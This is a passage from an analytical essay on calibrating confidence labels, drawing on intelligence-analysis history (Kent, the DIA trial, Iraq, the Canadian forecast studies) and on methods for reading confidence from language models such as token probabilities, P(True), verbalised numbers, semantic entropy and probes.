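A calibration record applies only to the system that produced it. GlassBallAI's thousands of older confidence values, for example, are not a record for its new probability field. If ten of System B's 90% judgements are settled each month, collecting 86 will take almost nine months. The developer may well have replaced the underlying model by then, and the new model may be more accurate but worse calibrated. Changing the prompt can have the same effect. Even if the system stays the same, the world can change so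 that judgements labelled 90% no longer prove true 90% of the time.

A new version of an AI system may not be as well calibrated as the old one, though after a small change the old record may be a reasonable starting guess. The developer should still report results separately for each version, because pooling them could hide a deterioration for months.

Many analytic judgements are never settled as true or false. Whether a minister resigned to avoid an inquiry, or whether a country has a secret weapons programme, may remain uncertain for decades. "If sanctions end, exports will double" can't be scored if the sanctions stay. The judgements that do settle are not a random sample of all judgements, because they tend to concern public events with near deadlines. Suppose a system gives 200 judgements a confidence level of 90%, and 100 of them settle, 90 as true. Its record looks perfect. But if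 only 70 of the other 100 are true, the real figure for all 200 is 80%, and no scoring rule can detect the difference because the unsettled judgements can't be scored.

Warnings are also hard to score because acting on them can change the outcome. Suppose a system correctly estimates an 80% chance of invasion if nobody responds. The government reinforces the border, which cuts the chance to 40%, and no invasion comes. The forecast is scored as an error, although the warning may have been right and useful. If governments respond this way to half of such warnings, invasions will follow only 60% of the time, and the system will look badly overconfident even though its estimates were correct.

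The system could instead forecast what will happen after the government has read the forecast. But suppose the government acts only on probabilities above 50%. If the system states 80%, the government acts and the true chance becomes 40%. If the system states 40%, the government does nothing and the true chance stays at 80%, so no number the system publishes will be correct. Foster and Vohra's randomising doesn't help, because in their game the outcome can't depend on which number the coin produces, whereas the government acts on the published number. The best solution is probably to state two probabilities, one for if the government acts and one for if it doesn't, although only the one that matches what the government does can be scored.

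### Calibrated values that mislead a careful reader

Even if none of these problems arises and a system has a long, relevant record of perfect calibration, its labels can still lead a sensible reader to the wrong decision. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* for readers who combine the system's number with their own opinion.

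Their proof includes a small example that can be retold as a story about an embassy. An official must evacuate staff if an attack is more likely than not. The official's concern is low, medium or high, and the machine puts the chance of attack at 40%, 50% or 80%. Six combinations of concern and forecast occur, all equally often. The table shows the true chance of attack in each.

| Official's concern | Machine states 40% | Machine states 50% | Machine states 80% |
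|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | does not occur | does not occur |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | does not occur |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The machine is perfectly calibrated, because the chances in each column average to the number it gives. The official's concern is also informative, since attacks follow low concern 20% of the time, medium concern 50% and high concern 60%.

The best policy is to evacuate in the three cells marked 80% and stay in the three marked 20%, which is the right decision 80% of the time. Oddly, this means that when the machine gives 50%, the official should evacuate if moderately concerned but stay if highly concerned. This could happen in practice if, for example, the same false rumour caused both the official's alarm and the machine's 50%.

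Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a reader rational if greater confidence, whether the reader's own or the machine's, never makes the reader less willing to act. A rational official can't follow the best policy. The most successful policy they can follow is to evacuate in all three high-concern cells and in the medium-concern cell at 50%, which is right 70% of the time. The theorem shows that there are infinitely many such situations, but not how common they are.

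"Rational" here means reasonable for an official who has the whole table. In practice, the official sees one case at a time and would need a long record of both their own opinions and the machine's to learn the table. The theorem challenges the assumption that readers can simply add a calibrated number to whatever they already think. A reader who ignores their own opinion avoids this problem. The best policy using the machine's number alone is to act whenever it passes a fixed threshold, but in the embassy example that policy is right only 60% of the time.

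A condition called alignment fixes this problem. It requires that if neither the reader's confidence nor the machine's is lower in one case than in another, the event must be at least as likely in that case, within a small tolerance. The embassy table violates this condition because the chance of attack falls from 80% to 20% when the official's concern rises from medium to high and the machine still states 50%. If alignment holds, some rational policy is optimal or nearly so, and the possible loss shrinks in proportion to the tolerance.

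Multicalibration produces alignment if the subgroups are the reader's own levels of confidence. Before printing a number, the machine would receive the information that the official is highly concerned, and it would then print 20% instead of 50%. The official could evacuate whenever the number exceeded 50% and would be right 80% of the time. This could work for one official at a screen, but it is much harder for a published report, because its readers hold different opinions and the system doesn't have that information.

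Some evidence suggests that people behave as the theory assumes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed about 15,000 predictions by 471 Americans, who judged which period a painting came from, whether an online post was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed and whether a person earned more than $50,000. The higher the machine's confidence, the further people moved towards its answer, whatever their initial view. Alignment nearly held for the city task and failed most clearly for the income task. The data came from another team's experiment and the tasks differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

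In a later experiment, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*) deliberately varied alignment, or how well people's own confidence fitted with the AI's. They had 703 people guess the colour of a card drawn from a partly hidden pile. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the experimenters changed their alignment by varying which cards each group saw. Among people whose first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at a rate at least 15 percentage points higher. Calibration was identical across the groups, so it can't explain the difference. Applying multicalibration to the worst-aligned group gained only about 2 points, which suggests that misalignment is harder to repair in practice than in theory.

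The most useful confidence level to display also depends on its purpose. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged images of blood cells. Seeing calibrated confidence levels from the model did not improve people's own calibration after the AI was removed, but seeing more cautious, worse-calibrated ones did.

### Whether an imperfect record beats none

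Defenders of published records can accept all of this and still argue that an imperfect record is better than none. Their best argument is that readers need a record to correct a faulty system's numbers, as with System C in the previous section. Foster and Hart prove that this correction works even when the pattern of events keeps changing. Someone who replaces each forecast with the past frequency for the same stated number will, in the long run, beat the original Brier score by at least the original forecasts' calibration error.

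The four tasks also partly support the reply. The experimenters told participants only that the advice was 80% accurate, which is about the most minimal record possible, and people with the advice did better than people without it on every task. On the paintings, participants' confidence ranked a random pair of cases correctly 82% of the time with advice and about 73% without. But the machine alone managed about 87%, and people with advice beat it on only one task, the cities, so they didn't make full use of the advice. Because the experiment tested the advice and the accuracy claim together, it can't show how much the claim contributed.

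System B's judgements allow a more direct test. Suppose an official loses 1 unit by checking a judgement, which always reveals any error, and 7 units by acting on a false one. If the true probability that the judgement is correct is 90%, skipping the check has an expected loss of 0.7 units, so the official should skip it. At 80%, the expected loss is 1.4 units, so the official should check.

| What the official knows | What the official does | Cost, 30 election judgements | Cost, 20 weapons judgements | Total |
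|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | Checks everything | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Overall record of 90% | Checks nothing | 7 | 28 | 35 |
| Separate records of 97% and 80% | Checks weapons only | 7 | 20 | 27 |

The reply is right over all 50 judgements, because relying on the overall record cuts the cost from 50 to 35. But it is wrong for an official who handles only weapons, whose cost rises from 20 to 28 because the record leads them to skip checks that were worth making. Foster and Hart's correction wouldn't help, because judgements with this label are already right 90% of the time overall. Separate records would help if each contained enough settled judgements to be trusted.

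The result also depends on what readers would do without a record. An official who would have trusted the weapons judgements anyway loses 28 either way, so the overall record does that official no harm. It does the most harm to careful readers, who would otherwise have checked the judgements.

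## The record of confidence labels written by human analysts

American analysts discussed how to attach confidence to their figures as early as 1953, in a paper on Soviet production statistics. AI systems now use the vocabulary that these analysts and their successors developed, but very few agencies have checked how often judgements with a given label proved true.

### Kent's table and the 1976 trial

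*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) begins with an officer giving a briefing from an aerial photograph. The officer reports a new airfield as a fact, calls it "almost certainly" military, and adds that it is "possible" the country will turn it into a strategic staging base. "Almost certainly" gives listeners a rough idea of the odds, but "possible" barely narrows them. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wanted analysts to use a few words of likelihood with fixed meanings, so he proposed a table of them.

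| Kent's term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent called the supporters of such tables "mathematicians" and their opponents "poets". The poets mostly won, and the CIA's later introduction to the essay says that Kent's efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail". The table also covered only likelihood, and the essay does not discuss confidence in the evidence.

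The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, went further and tried using percentages. Senior Pentagon officials had complained for years about phrases such as "it is believed", and General Samuel Wilson, later DIA's director, wondered why analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes the resulting trial, which began in January 1976. Analysts gave a judgement a percentage for how likely it was to be valid and a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the source material. DIA was therefore reporting probability and analytic confidence as separate ratings nearly forty years before Directive 203 told analysts to separate them.

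DIA then surveyed 750 readers and received 128 replies. Most respondents liked the percentages and said the numbers increased their confidence in the information and in DIA's judgement, but few liked the letters. In July 1976 DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgements in one of its main report series. The percentages continued to appear there until at least August 1977.

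Marchio found no definitive explanation for why the practice ended, but its main sponsors left in 1977 and many readers outside the Pentagon had never asked for numbers. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote some of the reports, also blamed poor training and inconsistent tracking of whether the judgements proved accurate. The survey showed that percentages made readers trust the judgements more, at least among the sixth who replied, but DIA had no adequate record to show whether that trust was justified.

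### "High confidence" on Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq still had active missile, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and was expanding some of them. The United States invaded the following year, but searchers did not find the weapons.

The estimate did not define "high confidence". Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that it could have meant a 90% chance that the programmes existed, or a chance nearer 60% with most analysts agreeing that the judgement was probably right. These readings have very different implications for a decision to go to war, yet hardly anyone inside or outside government asked at the time which one the analysts meant.

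One wrong judgement proves little about calibration. The clearer fault was that readers could not see how much the conclusion relied on Saddam Hussein's past behaviour and how little on new evidence. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion. The evidence on Iraq did not justify the label "high confidence", but nobody measured how much that label added to readers' trust.

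In 2004, Congress passed a law requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. The National Intelligence Council began printing a text box explaining its terms, with a warning that a "high confidence" judgement may still be wrong. A 2007 version of Directive 203 then instructed analysts to state their confidence and explain it.

According to the National Intelligence University review that ODNI released, senior readers then complained that they could not follow sentences that mixed likelihood with confidence. In 2013 a deputy director of national intelligence told analysts to separate the two, and the rule entered Directive 203 in 2015. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. The review also notes that analysts seem to rate most products "moderate". If so, the label helps readers as little as System A's constant 60%. According to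 the review, none of these revisions had shown that confidence levels accurately convey how uncertain a judgement is. Its options for the future include replacing confidence levels.

### What 1,514 Canadian forecasts showed

The best measurement of analysts' accuracy comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which studied reports that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts the analysts gave their forecasts numbers on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10 out of 10, but the finished reports used only words.

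The reports contained 3,881 judgements. About 15% were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely") and 25% explained past or present events, which left 2,315 unconditional forecasts. Of these, 1,943 had numbers. The others used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too vague to translate into numbers. Two outside experts determined what had happened. They agreed on 90% of a sample of 50 forecasts that both coded. After dropping forecasts with unclear outcomes and a few others, Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 to score.

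The results were very good. About 94% of the forecasts fell on the correct side of 50%. In a random pair of one event that happened and one that did not, the event that happened had the higher probability about 94% of the time. The Brier score was 0.074, which splits into the three parts described earlier:

0.074 = 0.016 (calibration error) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (base-rate uncertainty)

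The analysts' discrimination was about three-quarters of the maximum possible, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The typical gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency was about 13 percentage points, nearly all of it from underconfidence. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than the stated probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policy. The analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they were not just keeping to the middle of the scale.

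Mandel and Barnes removed most of the error with a simple recalibration. They moved each number towards the nearer end of the scale, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%, which cut the typical gap to under 5 points. However, they tested the rule on the same forecasts they derived it from, and they warn other organisations not to copy it without studying their own errors. Because the rule turns every 90% into a certainty, a single miss at that level would also receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. An agency worried about false near-certainties would do better to stop at 97% or 98%.

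The exclusions do not explain the result. When Mandel and Barnes added back the forecasts with vague words and scored each as 50%, the Brier score rose only to 0.097. A bigger worry is that the questions may have been easy. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) notes that 96% of the forecasts had horizons under a year and that more than half earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0 or 0.01. The experts who called some forecasts "harder" did so afterwards, when hindsight could affect their ratings. Tetlock's earlier study had found political experts overconfident, but many of those forecasts looked five years or more ahead. In a later American forecasting tournament with similar horizons, the best teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts.

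*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, started with 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which used words that could be translated into numbers. It again found very good calibration and discrimination, with underconfidence. Forecasts that reports highlighted as key judgements did as well as forecasts in general, so trivial predictions buried in the text were probably not inflating the scores. This answers part of the objection, although key judgements may be easy too. The evidence supports only the conclusion that these analysts were good but somewhat underconfident forecasters of events in the coming year.

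Other national security officials made the opposite error, overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, covers more than 60,000 assessments by about 2,000 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and especially prone to believing things that were false. Some questions were about the present and others about the future, such as the chances of a declared ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by a given date, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance.

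The two results are compatible because the tasks were so different. The Canadians wrote about regions they knew well, and managers reviewed each forecast before it went out, whereas Friedman's officials answered survey questions. The contrast suggests that overconfidence depends heavily on how an organisation produces and checks judgements, but nobody has tested this by putting the same people through both procedures.

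### What an unscored agency cannot claim

Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track their forecasting accuracy and so do not know how accurate or biased their forecasts are. These organisations can say that their analysts followed the official procedure, but they cannot say whether 55–80% of their "likely" judgements prove true, whether their high-confidence judgements fail less often than their moderate-confidence ones, or whether a new standard has improved either result. They also can't assume that the Canadian result applies to them, because their own analysts may have the opposite bias.

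The agency's critics are no better able to judge its record. The public hears about failures such as Iraq because they were failures, and nobody keeps a matching list of correct judgements.

The Canadian study scored stated probabilities, not ratings of low, moderate or high confidence, so it provides no evidence that those ratings separate sound judgements from weak ones.

### How people read the words

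Accurate probabilities are of little use if readers misunderstand them. In 1961 American military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as favourable odds.

Analysts do not agree on the words either. In *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami (2018) asked 26 British intelligence analysts to describe in their own words the chance of a pointer stopping on black, using eleven discs that ranged from 0% to 100% black. They used 145 different phrases. "Likely" covered chances from 60% to 80%, "unlikely" from 10% to 40%, and "possible" from 10% to 60%. None of the analysts used "realistic possibility", although it was an official British term. In an earlier study that Dhami summarises, 119 CIA analysts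 used 170 phrases, but each analyst ranked their own phrases fairly consistently, so the difficulty is mostly that different analysts use the words differently.

An official word list helps only if readers know it and can set aside the words' ordinary meanings. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets on the British terms, plus "roughly even chance" from the American list. Each participant saw a chart linking twelve people to an insurgent group and estimated the probability that each person belonged to it. The links were labelled with words in one version, while in the others they varied in darkness or thickness, without a key.

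| Term | Official midpoint | Median reading |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 2.5% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 15% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | 60% |
| Likely | 65% | 70% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 95% |

The words from "likely" upwards worked quite well on average, but "remote chance" failed badly. Its median reading was three times that of "highly unlikely", although it is supposed to mean a lower probability, and individual readings ranged from 5% to 65%. This may be partly because the participants were not native English speakers, but allied countries regularly share reports in English.

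Pictures did not significantly reduce the disagreement over what each level meant. Across all the levels, the highest and lowest readings differed by an average of 64 percentage points for words, 56 for darkness and 53 for thickness, but the differences between formats were not statistically significant. When the same item appeared twice, participants gave the same answer 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. A key might have made the pictures easier to interpret. Dhami and colleagues did not test numbers because intelligence agencies have been reluctant to use them as their main way of expressing probability.

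### Three meanings of "confidence"

A confidence rating is harder to interpret than a word for likelihood because it does not correspond to an agreed quantity. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide analytic confidence into three parts.

- Reliability of the evidence is how far a judgement depends on facts about the case and not on the analyst's prior assumptions.
- Range of reasonable opinion is how widely well-informed people could differ about the probability.
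- Responsiveness to new information is how far the probability might move with more time and research. Confidence is higher when it would move less.

The discovery of a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007 shows why the first part matters. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush that the site was certainly part of a weapons programme, but that he had only low confidence because he could find no other parts of the programme. Bush decided not to strike. The National Intelligence University review treats near-certainty with low confidence as nonsense, as in its Sylvania example. But Hayden's statement makes sense if the certainty came from general knowledge of what such a reactor is for.

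The hunt for Osama bin Laden illustrates the other two parts. In 2011 the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%, while Morell put it at 60%. President Obama asked why they differed, and learned that Morell distrusted circumstantial evidence after Iraq. A single label of "moderate confidence" would have hidden both the disagreement and the reason for it. Between autumn 2010 and spring 2011 the agencies also ran out of practical ways to learn more, so waiting was no longer likely to improve the estimate.

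Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the distinctions in two experiments. In the first, 223 military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The stated probability varied by 15 percentage points, and each of the three parts of confidence was either favourable or unfavourable. The probability and all three parts independently affected the answers, but the effect of reliable evidence on whether to approve the action narrowly missed statistical significance.

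The officials used the information sensibly. Their willingness to delay averaged 4.3 on a seven-point scale when the analysts agreed and did not expect to change their view. It rose to 5.0 when the analysts disagreed, and to between 5.2 and 5.3 when more research could change the estimate, whether or not the analysts disagreed.

In the second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each made ten political forecasts and rated the three parts of confidence on five-point scales. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and a quarter of the forecasts had ratings at least three points apart. The differences were not just random, since they followed consistent patterns from question to question. For Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 election, for example, people typically reported plenty of reliable evidence but wide room for disagreement.

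Both experiments suggest that a one-word confidence label leaves out information that people can supply and use. But the first experiment used invented cases, and neither tested whether the ratings were accurate. A statement that the evidence is reliable can influence an official even if the statement is false.

### The dispute over numbers

Analysts have long resisted using numbers to express uncertainty. Dhami summarises an earlier study by Friedman and Zeckhauser of 379 declassified American estimates written between 1964 and 1994. Only 4% contained numerical odds or percentages, and about 18% gave no indication of how uncertain the forecast was.

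The most common objection to numerical probabilities is false precision. Several analysts in the 1976 trial warned that percentages could suggest more exactness than the data or a hunch about the future justified. The usual reply is that numbers can be as rough as the analyst likes. Kent's "give or take" ranges were wide, and an analyst can write "60–80%". "Likely" is as much of a guess as 70%, and its vagueness makes it harder to see how the guess should affect a decision. Analysts also tend to combine verbal judgements by guesswork, and less accurately than with numbers, according to research reviewed by Dhami and colleagues.

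This reply addresses what a number means but not how people react to it. DIA's readers said that percentages made them more confident in its judgements, as the critics had feared. Rounding the number or adding a range may not prevent that. A published record of how such judgements turned out would at least let readers check whether their extra trust was justified.

Analysts also fear blame. Canadian analysts worried that managers would use numbers to evaluate them, because numbers are easy to score. The Brier score treats a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad, but politicians do not. Tetlock and Mellers note that an analyst whose only error was missing World War III should not expect praise. After a public failure, agencies tend to overcorrect by raising more alarms, or fewer, without getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

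Supporters reply that keeping score protects analysts because a record of several hundred forecasts puts one bad miss in context, but this works only if ministers and legislators look at the whole record, which they have little reason to do during a scandal. Fear of blame is therefore a rational reason for an individual analyst to prefer words to numbers. It is a poor reason for an agency, because vague words also prevent the agency from learning from its errors. The Canadian unit's workable compromise was to score numbers internally and print words. Its managers could learn how accurate the forecasts were, but its readers still had to guess what the words meant.

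### What carries over to machines

Confidence labels written by AI have almost the same vocabulary problems as those written by human analysts. A reader who takes "remote chance" to mean 30% will misread it whether a person or a machine wrote it. AI-assisted analysis should therefore include a number beside the word and specify which kind of confidence a rating describes. Human analysts may resist adding numbers because they take professional pride in their prose or object to percentages, but those obstacles don't apply to a machine.

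AI systems are far easier to test than human analysts. The Canadian unit needed nearly seven years to produce 1,514 forecasts that could be scored. An AI system could answer that many questions in a day, although it would take just as long to learn the outcomes. Testers can also measure how a system responds to new information by asking it the same question with and without a new report and comparing the two probabilities. A human analyst who has read the report can't answer as if they hadn't. An agency that uses AI therefore has much less excuse for not keeping a record.

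AI systems may not share the Canadian analysts' caution, however. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious partly because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, and knew that a serious error could damage their careers. An AI system doesn't face these pressures. Any caution it shows comes from its training and instructions, and it could as easily be overconfident. If it is, applying the Canadian correction could make its judgements less accurate. System C's 10% judgements, for example, proved true 30% of the time, and the Canadian rule would change them to 0%.

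Thousands of test questions also leave out much of what analysts write. Only 39% of the judgements in the Canadian reports received a score, because the rest were conditional, explanatory, too vague or impossible to settle.

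## How confidence is read from a language model, and how accurate it is

An "80%" beside a language model's judgement can come from several procedures, and the same model may produce a different number under each. Developers can read the probabilities the model calculates as it writes, ask it to mark its own answer true or false, ask it to state its confidence as a number, compare several of its answers to the same question, or train a small program to estimate confidence from its internal state.

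### The probability of the answer itself

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Suppose an analyst asks whether a ceasefire will hold until March and offers two options, (A) yes and (B) no. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the software divides 0.60 by their sum, 0.75, and reports an 80% chance of "yes". Developers can do this only if they have access to the token probabilities, which some companies don't release.

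This worked well on an earlier generation of models. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, but only when they saw lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made them less accurate and worse calibrated. A version trained further on human feedback was badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted its probabilities.

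Analytic reports are free text, which makes confidence hard to read from the model's probabilities. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities. The model also divides its probability among all the ways of saying the same thing, so "The ceasefire will hold" may get a low probability only because "The truce will last" was nearly as likely.

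Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons at length before it answers, as many current models do. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer should be C", the next "C" is almost certain whether or not C is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, when they compared token probabilities with the confidence that three models stated in words. The token probabilities tended to be higher and slightly worse calibrated.

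A small model's token probabilities can be less accurate than a constant estimate of 50% on noisy questions about people. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model that predicted which items users would "like" online. It was right 54% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.294, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% (lower is better), and its confidence was nearly as high when it was wrong as when it was right.

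### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues turned any free-text answer into a two-option question. The model first answers normally. It then receives a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and two options for judging that answer: (A) true or (B) false. The software reads the probability the model assigns to "A", which the researchers called P(True). Because both options are single letters, differences in wording no longer matter.

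P(True) was poorly calibrated when the model had no examples to follow, and usually lay near 50%. With twenty worked examples in the prompt, it became reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also improved P(True) on short questions, but helped less with long answers such as computer programs. The researchers noted that, regardless of the prompt, a model tends to find its own answers plausible, which makes them harder to judge than answers someone else wrote.

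### Asking for a number

The simplest method, verbalised confidence, is to prompt the model to write a probability beside its answer. This needs only the chat interface, so it works with any model.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared self-reported confidence with two alternatives on 100 trivia questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, then in a second call gave the probability that its answer was correct. The researchers call this second number P(True), although they took it from the model's written response and had no access to token probabilities. Each model also answered the question three more times, and the share of those answers that matched the first was the third confidence score.

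| Source of the confidence level | DeepSeek: Brier score | DeepSeek: pairs ranked correctly | Sonnet: Brier score | Sonnet: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number written with the answer | 0.042 | 95.6% | 0.049 | 93.7% |
| Number written in a second call | 0.132 | 92.0% | 0.061 | 95.9% |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.057 | 76.5% | 0.148 | 79.0% |
| Always stating the model's accuracy | 0.083 | 50% | 0.074 | 50% |

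"Pairs ranked correctly" measures discrimination with random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, as in the GlassBallAI test. The last row is a benchmark calculated from the models' accuracy, which was 90.9% for DeepSeek and 91.9% for Sonnet. For both models, the number written with the answer scored much better than the benchmark. DeepSeek's second number scored worse than the benchmark despite good discrimination, because it was far too low, averaging 78% for answers that were right 91% of the time.

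These results are impressive for such an inexpensive method, but they rest on very few errors. After the researchers dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek had nine errors and Sonnet eight. If DeepSeek had made one more error with higher confidence than all its right answers, its score would have fallen from 95.6% to about 86%. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for firm comparisons.

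The answer key was also faulty, and the automatic scorer marked four of DeepSeek's correct answers and three of Sonnet's as wrong. This made the models look more overconfident than they were. The researchers found these mistakes by inspecting every answer marked wrong. They did not describe a similar check of the answers marked correct, so some wrong answers may still be counted as correct.

The probability a model states also depends on how the prompt asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for its probability again in different words, or asked for the probability that it was wrong and subtracted that from 100%. The stated probability changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. For between 4% and 9% of the answers it crossed 80%, which would matter to an agency that checked only judgements below 80%.

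### Comparing repeated answers

If a model gives a different answer each time someone asks the same question, its answer is probably a guess. But it is hard to ignore differences that are only in wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a solution to this problem.

1. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
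2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups.

The measure of spread is entropy. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose the question is which country brokered a ceasefire. If all ten answers mean Qatar, the entropy is 0. If seven mean Qatar, two Egypt and one Turkey, it is 0.80. If all ten name different countries, it is 2.30. This version only counts answers, so it doesn't need token probabilities. The original version weights the answers by those probabilities and performed about equally well.

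On models of that time, such as Meta's LLaMA 2, semantic entropy ranked 79% of pairs correctly, averaged over 30 combinations of model and task. P(True) ranked 70% correctly, and entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning was within a point of that. But in the test by Meyer and colleagues, repeated answers came last. That test used a different method, matching three extra answers by their wording, which allows only four possible scores. Newer models may also make fewer random errors, so that a larger share of their errors are consistent.

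This method misses errors that a model makes consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues said from the start. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer. A note saying "all four answers agree" would have given an official no reason to doubt those answers.

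Agreement among repeated answers is not a probability either, because it depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), one model answered the same forecasting questions ten times at each of ten temperatures. The share of answers that matched the most common one fell from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest, but accuracy fell only from about 37% to 33%. Also, a model that gives a ceasefire a 60% chance of holding may well answer "yes" all ten times when asked whether it will hold, which is complete agreement on an answer that, by the model's own estimate, has a 40% chance of being wrong.

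Averaging confidence over several wordings of a question can make it more accurate. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, gave small open models 7,731 facts to complete, such as the country where a person died, each in five wordings. With a single wording, token-based confidence was too high for nearly all the models. They averaged the confidence in the chosen answer over the five wordings, counting a wording as zero if it produced a different answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 11 percentage points to 3.

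### Reading the internal state

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer will be right. Training a probe requires a large set of answers already marked right or wrong. It also requires access to the activations, which only the developer can see unless the model is openly released.

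Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, it was well calibrated on trivia, but this did not carry over to a test of completing stories. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. Adding stories and other tasks to the training lowered the score to 0.108.

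Sarfati and colleagues used probes to study Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast news events. A typical question was which court would hold a rapper's first hearing, and the model gave a short answer and a probability. They trained the probes on thousands of such forecasts and tested them on 302 new questions, with ten answers to each. They repeated the study on two general-purpose models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

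| Model | ECE, written number | ECE, probe | Pairs ranked correctly, written number | Pairs ranked correctly, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 76% | 76% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 67% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 69% | 78% |

When Eternis-Forecaster stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The probe's estimates were much closer to the outcomes. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence comes more from how a model reports its confidence than from its internal estimate of whether it is right.

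The evidence for Eternis-Forecaster doesn't quite support that. The probe was trained on thousands of marked answers, while the written numbers were compared without correction. Both separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, so a simple correction fitted to the same past answers might have closed much of the gap, just as knowing System C's record turns its labels into System B's. When the researchers corrected one model's written numbers on competition mathematics, those numbers had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

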